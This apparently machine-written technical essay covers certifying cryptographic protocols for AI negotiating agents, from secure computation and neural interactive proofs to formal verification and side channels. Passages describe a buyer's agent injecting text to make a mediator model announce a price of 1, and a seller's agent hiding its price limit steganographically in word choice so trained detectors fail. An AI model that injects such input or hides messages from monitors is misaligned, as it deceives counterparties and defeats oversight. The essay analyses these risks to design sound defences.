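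At five minutes per token, a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours, so secure computation of a language model is impractical for a negotiation. Proofs are now feasible, though still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 to 526 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2 models with only 16 tokens of context. With a modern graphics processor, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs 6.4 cents, which is small for a trade worth hundreds of dollars.

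Sable's proof is not zero-knowledge, so it reveals some information about the computation, and Solberg intends it for models with public weights and for auditors. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights, but Solberg says each of its proofs normally checks only one token. Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original in only 86 percent of positions, so the parties have to adopt the whole-number version as their mediator.

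Neither secure computation nor a proof makes the model harder to manipulate. Suppose the buyer's agent adds text to its input that makes the model announce a price of 1. Secure computation will run the model on this text without revealing it, and a proof will correctly confirm that the model announced 1. The simulator can reproduce the attack by passing the same text to the mediator, so the protocol is still secure. But the equilibrium result no longer helps, because the agent would gain by sending such text even to a trustworthy mediator.

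### Training provers, verifiers and simulators

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, made an early attempt to have neural networks learn proof protocols instead of following ones that people designed. A weak but trusted network, the verifier, learns to question a stronger, untrusted one, the prover. Their definition of zero knowledge is the classical statistical one. For every verifier $v'$ that might try to learn too much from the prover $p$, there must be a simulator $z$, with the same limits as the verifiers, such that for every true statement $x$

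$$\tfrac12\sum_m \Big|\Pr[\langle p,v'\rangle(x)=m]-\Pr[z(x)=m]\Big| \ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The sum runs over all possible conversations $m$, and $\langle p,v'\rangle(x)$ is the conversation the prover and the verifier actually have. The left side equals the largest advantage any distinguisher could have, even with unlimited computing power. For example, if real conversations take one of two forms with equal probability, and simulated ones take the first form 60 percent of the time, this advantage is 0.1.

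To train for this property, Hammond and Adam-Day add two networks to the game. A cheating verifier is trained to draw the prover into conversations that the simulator can't reproduce, and the simulator is trained to reproduce them. The prover's score falls when the simulator does badly, so the prover learns to avoid messages that reveal more than the answer.

They prove that if a problem has a zero-knowledge proof system of this kind, every approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium* of the game is such a system. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, players commit to their strategies in sequence. Here the verifier commits first, then the prover, and the other players respond. The theorem does not include the converse, that every zero-knowledge proof system is an equilibrium of the game.

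Halpern and Pass's theorem covers a whole class of payoffs. Hammond and Adam-Day instead choose the payoffs so that networks that play the game well enough end up with a secure proof. Their guarantee therefore depends on training reaching an equilibrium, where the prover does well against the worst cheating verifier on the worst input. In practice, training uses a sample of inputs and may stop at a strategy that small changes can't improve but larger ones might.

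In the first experiment, the networks had to decide whether small random graphs were isomorphic. Verifiers that couldn't do this alone became almost perfect by questioning the prover. When Hammond and Adam-Day gave the simulator's performance more weight in the prover's score, the difference between real and simulated conversations tended to shrink. In the second experiment, GPT-4o mini learned to question GPT-4o about whether a program met its specification. The best protocols raised its accuracy by about 11 percent compared with a verifier trained alone, but the experiment didn't test secrecy. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

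Huang and colleagues later applied a similar idea to negotiation, training agents against a network that guesses secrets. That network stayed fixed during training, so it didn't adapt as the agents' behavior changed. Against a different guesser, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 83 percent of its reduction in leakage. This suggests that it had learned more than how to defeat one opponent, though two guessers are a small sample of the possible attackers.

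### Why a failed search proves so little

The simulator has failed if a trained distinguisher can tell real conversations from simulated ones. But such a distinguisher may exist even if training doesn't produce it, because training tries only a tiny fraction of all feasible programs.

Suppose whoever trained the seller's agent made it encrypt its price limit with a secret key and encode the result in its choice of synonyms. If the encryption is sound, the choices look random without the key, and no feasible amount of training will reveal a pattern. But a distinguisher with the key written into it can read the limit every time. The definition of security also covers that distinguisher, so the protocol is insecure even though every trained distinguisher fails.

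Even for a single known attack, testing can establish only a modest bound on the success rate. If an attack fails 300 times in a row, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below $2^{-40}$, a designer would need more than three trillion failures in a row. These tests would not bound the success rate of a different attack.

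In the experiments on prompt injection and leakage, the results depended heavily on the attacker and how it was run. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it withstood 150 tries in every scenario. When a copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked it, it withstood only 87 percent of scenarios. A designer who tested only with the weaker models would have missed these failures. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran one guesser at four randomness settings. Average leakage was about 26 percent at every setting, but the four sets of guesses together recovered 26 to 39 percent more facts than any single set.

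Goldreich and colleagues' proof for graph isomorphism needs no such search, because its simulator matches the distribution of real transcripts exactly. For trained networks, someone could in principle calculate the sum in Hammond and Adam-Day's definition. But 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{94}$ messages, and the calculation would cover only one verifier and one input. Cryptographers avoid such sums by proving that any successful distinguisher would solve a problem they believe to be hard. It is unclear how to derive such a proof from a language model's weights.

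## What would a certificate have to state?

A designer can prove a lot about code that takes only one answer from a language model. In the fixed-price version of the trading example, each agent's model decides only whether to accept the price, and cryptographic software does the rest. A *certificate* for that software would state a security guarantee and every assumption it depends on.

Suppose the two agents are trading a patent. Each side's limit lies between 0 and 8 million dollars, with all values equally likely, and the price is 4 million. Only the buyer's software learns whether both agents accept. If they do, it places an order, which the seller's software fills only if its own agent accepted. With a single recipient, the designer can use Micali and Pass's precise protocols for two players. If a step of computing costs $10^{-15}$ dollars, the certificate might look like this (the figures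 are illustrative):

| Entry | What the certificate states | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator's function | Takes a yes or no from each agent and tells the buyer's software whether both said yes | Proved that honest runs compute it; assumed that the owners want it |
| Coalition set $\mathcal Z$ | The buyer alone, or the seller alone | Assumed |
| Network model | One-second rounds; a later message counts as silence | Delays measured; assumed to stay the same |
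| Complexity function | One unit for every $10^{12}$ steps or part of them, at 0.001 dollars per unit | Measured |
| Precision $p$ | The simulator costs at most 10 times as much as the attack, run by run | Proved |
| Error $\varepsilon$ | $2^{-40}$ per session | Proved from the hardness assumption |
| Compute budget | 2 million dollars per session, or $2\times10^{24}$ steps over all sessions | Price measured; attacker's wealth assumed |
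| Hardness assumption | No program within the whole budget solves the underlying problem with probability above $2^{-61}$ | Assumed |
| Stakes | 10 million dollars between a player's best and worst outcomes | Assumed |
| Sessions | At most 1,000, one after another, with new keys each time | Proved if verified code enforces the limit |
| Expiry | After a year, after any change to the code, or when someone publishes an attack that needs fewer than $2^{142}$ steps | Assumed that nobody has such an attack in secret |

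The designer also has to show that honest use of the mediator is a $p$-robust equilibrium. This holds for every $p$, as in the earlier fixed-price game, because an agent's answer can't change the price and honest trading earns each side far more than it costs. Each side earns 500,000 dollars on average and uses one unit of computing, which costs a tenth of a cent with or without the mediator.

The complexity function in the table counts only steps. Halpern and Pass note that a designer can encode several resources, such as time and memory, in one number, but that a higher number is then not necessarily worse. The equivalence theorem assumes that a player's payoff never rises with that player's own complexity, so a designer who counts both time and memory would have to combine them in a way that keeps this true.

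### What the error is worth in dollars

A player's best outcome is a profit of 4 million dollars with no spending on computing. The worst is a loss of 4 million on the trade after spending 2 million on computing. The payoffs therefore span 10 million dollars, and the most that a player can expect to gain by deviating in one session is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 2^{-40} \approx 0.00001 \text{ dollars}.$$

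Over 1,000 sessions this adds up to about a cent. If a player could also sell what it learned about the other side for 5 million dollars, the span and the permitted gain would both rise by half.

A proof that the error is negligible would not support any such figure. For a key of $\lambda$ bits, the error could be $2^{-\lambda}$ or the smaller of 1 and $2^{1000-\lambda}$. Both are negligible because they eventually fall below every power of $1/\lambda$. But at 256 bits, the first permits an expected gain of about $10^{-70}$ dollars, while the second permits the full 10 million. With the second, the designer would need a key of 1,040 bits to reduce the error to $2^{-40}$.

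The designer therefore needs a proof with explicit numbers. Suppose that the simulator fails with probability at most $2^{-41}$, which leaves another $2^{-41}$ for attacks on the hard problem, and that the proof loses a factor of $2^{20}$ in linking the protocol to that problem. An attacker who spends the whole budget of about $2^{80.7}$ steps must then have at most a $2^{-61}$ chance of solving the problem. If the best attack is to guess a key, the key needs at least 142 bits.

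With a 128-bit key, the bound on the expected gain rises to about 6 cents per session. A 256-bit key leaves a wide margin, but a new algorithm that halved the exponent would raise the bound to about 6 cents again. The certificate would then expire, even though nobody would have the resources to complete the attack.

All these figures hold only if the assumptions are true. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds a practical attack within the year, the expected gain could be as high as 100,000 dollars, ten billion times the certified amount. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-60}$ would do almost nothing to reduce that risk. The designer would do better to look for a problem that more people have tried and failed to solve.

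### Proofs that a computer can check

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, surveys its uses in cryptography. A typical proof takes any attacker $\mathcal A$ on a protocol and builds from it a program $\mathcal B$ that attacks a hard problem. In the best case, the success probabilities and running times satisfy

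$$p_{\mathcal A} \le p_{\mathcal B} + \epsilon, \qquad t_{\mathcal B} \le t_{\mathcal A} + \delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are very small. Many proofs have multiplicative losses as well. A certificate needs these explicit inequalities, and a proof assistant can check them.

EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, compares two programs that make random choices, such as the real prover and the simulator in the graph isomorphism proof. The prover picks a random permutation $\pi$ and sends $\pi(G_1)$. When the simulator guesses that the challenge will be 0, it picks a random permutation $\psi$ and sends $\psi(G_0)$. If we pair each $\psi$ with $\pi = \psi\circ\varphi^{-1}$, both send the same graph. The prover answers challenge 0 with $\pi\circ\varphi$, which equals the simulator's answer, $\psi$. The pairing is one-to-one and all permutations are equally likely, so the two programs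 produce the same distribution. A person has to find the pairing, but EasyCrypt can check it.

Barthe reports that researchers have used EasyCrypt for zero-knowledge protocols, multiparty computation and a key protocol in Amazon's cloud service. EasyCrypt has built-in rules for comparing programs, which users have to trust. CryptHOL works inside Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, and supports simulation proofs for protocols that designers want to combine. Researchers have used it to verify commitments and secure two-party computations, which are close to what the patent trade needs.

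EasyUC (2019) extends EasyCrypt to universally composable security, which covers a protocol running alongside any others. *UC, Categorically* (2026) works toward rigorous proofs of the same kind, written as diagrams. Other recent work aims to reduce the human effort involved. *Scratchy* (2026) uses AI models with a visual scratchpad to generate EasyCrypt proofs, and *SMT-Boosted Security Types and Correctness for Low-Level MPC* (2026) combines type checking with an automatic solver to check low-level multiparty protocols.

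For the patent trade, a proof assistant could check that honest runs compute the mediator's function and that $\varepsilon$ follows from the hardness assumption. It could also check the precision, but this takes more work than an ordinary simulation proof, because the proof must bound how much computation the simulator uses in each run, not just in the worst case. EasyCrypt has some support for reasoning about computational complexity. No proof assistant can check who colludes, how much money an attacker has or whether a hard problem will stay hard.

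### From the protocol to the program

A proof about a protocol does not rule out mistakes in the software that runs it. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that cryptographic code rarely looks like the algorithm in a standard, because programmers optimize it for particular processors, and that a single missing bounds check can make a sound design insecure.

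Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project starts from *fuzz harnesses*, short test programs that developers already use to feed a library random data. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

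1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool generates the theorem that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

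People can skip the proofs, but they have to trust the theorem's statement, the models of the processor and operating system, and Rocq. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs.

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that sequence. In their example, the library wrongly limits each read to the size of the whole file instead of the part not yet read. The harness reads only once, so the proof succeeds. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file goes 16 bytes past the end, into memory that might hold a key.

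In 29 of the libraries, the harnesses used 22.1 percent of the available functions on average. Lim and colleagues wrote broader harnesses that use 89.3 percent and allow any legal order of calls, and released them as challenges for others to prove. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used cryptographic libraries with published proofs from the project, because a harness for more than 2,000 functions would be too large for people to review.

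This criticism limits what the proofs cover without making them wrong. For the patent trade, the designer could write a harness that runs the trading software on every possible sequence of incoming messages. The proof would then rule out crashes and memory errors, but the software could still send the seller's secret answer to the buyer.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the compiled code of libsignal, the main library of the messaging service Signal. These include secrecy of the initial key exchange and recovery of security after an attacker has stolen keys. The proof has about 6.5 million lines, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million. It depends on about 26,000 lines of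 specifications and processor models that people have to trust. The project is the best evidence so far that a designer could verify the trading software from the protocol to the machine code.

Such proofs also have to match the processor that runs the code. The Signal proofs are for ARM processors, and the Anthropic and Theorem proofs are for RISC-V, whereas many servers use x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof that covers a complete x86 program of this type running on Linux.

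### Leaks that the view leaves out

The simulator has to reproduce the attacker's view, which contains messages but not the time they took to arrive. Suppose the seller's software takes 3 milliseconds to process a yes and 2 to process a no. If the buyer's agent refuses the price, the mediator reports "no trade" whatever the seller answered, so the buyer should learn nothing about that answer. In the deployed system, however, the buyer can infer it from the delay. The protocol's proof is still correct, but only for a model that leaves out timing.

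Timing is a *side channel*, a physical effect of computing that reveals secrets, as are power use and traces left in a processor's shared memory. The usual defence against timing attacks is *constant-time* code, which never lets a secret decide which instructions run next or which memory addresses the program uses. In a formal proof, the designer assumes the attacker also sees these instructions and addresses, and shows that they don't depend on the secret.

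A programmer can follow these rules and still ship code that leaks because, as Barthe notes, mainstream compilers sometimes add a branch that depends on a secret. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that two verified compilers, Jasmin and a slightly modified version of CompCert, preserve the constant-time property. Alternatively, the designer can check the compiled program. Nasrabadi (2025) developed CryptoBap, a framework that verifies protocols directly in ARM and RISC-V machine code and also addresses leaks from the processor's internal workings.

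The Signal proof doesn't cover side channels. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, it also leaves out key generation, group chats and the Android and iOS apps. A certificate for the patent trade would need separate entries for side channels and the source of random bits. It would also have to cover the language model, whose thinking time might depend on its owner's limit. The software can hide that time by sending every answer at a fixed moment.

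### When a hash function replaces a coin toss

Many efficient protocols depend on a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. Real hash functions are short public programs, but the protocols' security proofs often treat them as a *random oracle*, an ideal function that returns a freshly drawn random string for each new input.

The *Fiat–Shamir* method, from 1986, uses a hash function so that a prover can produce a proof without exchanging messages with a verifier. In the graph isomorphism protocol, the prover would prepare the shuffled graphs for all the rounds at once, hash them and use the bits of the result in place of the verifier's coin tosses. A cheating prover can retry in private until the bits match the ones it prepared for, and if the hash function were ideal, it could do no better. With 20 rounds this takes about a million attempts,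 so a designer would use 128 rounds or more.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes a better way to cheat in a standard system for proving that a program produced a certain output. The verifier draws a random number $r$ and uses it to check a combination of the outputs, without rerunning the program.

In a simplified version, a program has two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a cheat claims that both are 0. The verifier checks whether $y_1 + r\,y_2 = 0$. If the outputs are fixed and not both 0, at most one value of $r$ satisfies this equation. With $2^{128}$ possible values of $r$, the cheat has practically no chance of passing the check.

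Under Fiat–Shamir, $r$ is the hash of the prover's earlier messages, which depend on the program's input. The attacker writes a program that computes the same hash from its input and outputs $y_1 = -r$ and $y_2 = 1$. The check gives $-r + r\cdot 1 = 0$, so the verifier accepts a proof that both outputs are 0, although the second is always 1. This attack is impossible in the interactive version, because the verifier draws $r$ only after the prover has committed to the input.

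The attack disproved the belief that, with a good enough hash function, Fiat–Shamir makes this proof system secure for every program. Khovratovich and colleagues showed that for any hash function, an attacker can construct a program with a false proof. They could also rewrite any program so that it behaved exactly as before but admitted false proofs. They did not break any hash function or the interactive proof system, or show how to forge proofs about an ordinary program that the attacker did not help write.

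Cryptographers had long known of artificial protocols that are secure with an ideal hash function but insecure with any real one. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the new cases slightly less weird but still highly contrived, and doesn't expect them to lead to practical attacks. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) is more critical of ideal models, which it says can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

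In the patent trade, the software has to prove only that its messages follow the protocol. The designer writes that statement and the attacker chooses only an input, so this attack doesn't apply. But if the software uses Fiat–Shamir, the certificate needs the further assumption that the hash function is as good as an ideal one for this protocol. A longer key does not make this assumption safer. The designer can avoid the assumption by having each side send real random challenges, though this takes more messages.

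The danger is greater when one party proves that it ran an agreed AI model, because that party may also have supplied the program that describes the model. The other parties should insist on a program they wrote or checked themselves, since testing the program's outputs would not reveal the flaw.

### What existing certificates attest

Organisations already certify cryptographic products, but for different properties. Under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, accredited laboratories test a *cryptographic module*, such as a software library or a chip that stores keys. They compare its algorithms' outputs with known answers and check how it manages keys, tests itself and, at higher levels, resists physical tampering. A certified module could encrypt the patent trade's messages correctly while the protocol that uses it reveals the seller's answer.

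The Common Criteria, an international scheme, come closer to the certificate described here. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, which lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security functions the product provides. Evaluators examine the product against that list at one of seven assurance levels. A higher level requires more thorough evidence but does not imply a stronger security target. At the highest level, EAL7, the evidence must include formal proofs about the design. Barthe describes a project that built a Rocq model of the JavaCard virtual machine, which runs programs on smart cards, and used the model in an EAL7 certification.

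A security target could include much of the table for the patent trade, such as the mediator's function, the network model and the number of sessions, but the scheme doesn't require an $\varepsilon$, a simulator or any statement about the players' payoffs. An EAL7 certificate can therefore confirm that a product does what its security target describes, but not that two agents have no reason to cheat each other.

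Evaluators estimate the effort behind an attack by scoring the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it needs. Together, these scores serve as a rough compute budget. AI models make expertise and time harder to score. An evaluator who assumed that breaking HAWK would take a team of specialists several months would have rated its resistance too highly.

Certificates under FIPS 140-3 normally stay active for five years. That is reasonable for a tamper-resistant casing, but a new algorithm can suddenly invalidate a hardness assumption. The certificate for the patent trade therefore expires as soon as someone publishes a fast enough attack, and the trading software should check for notice of such an attack before each session.
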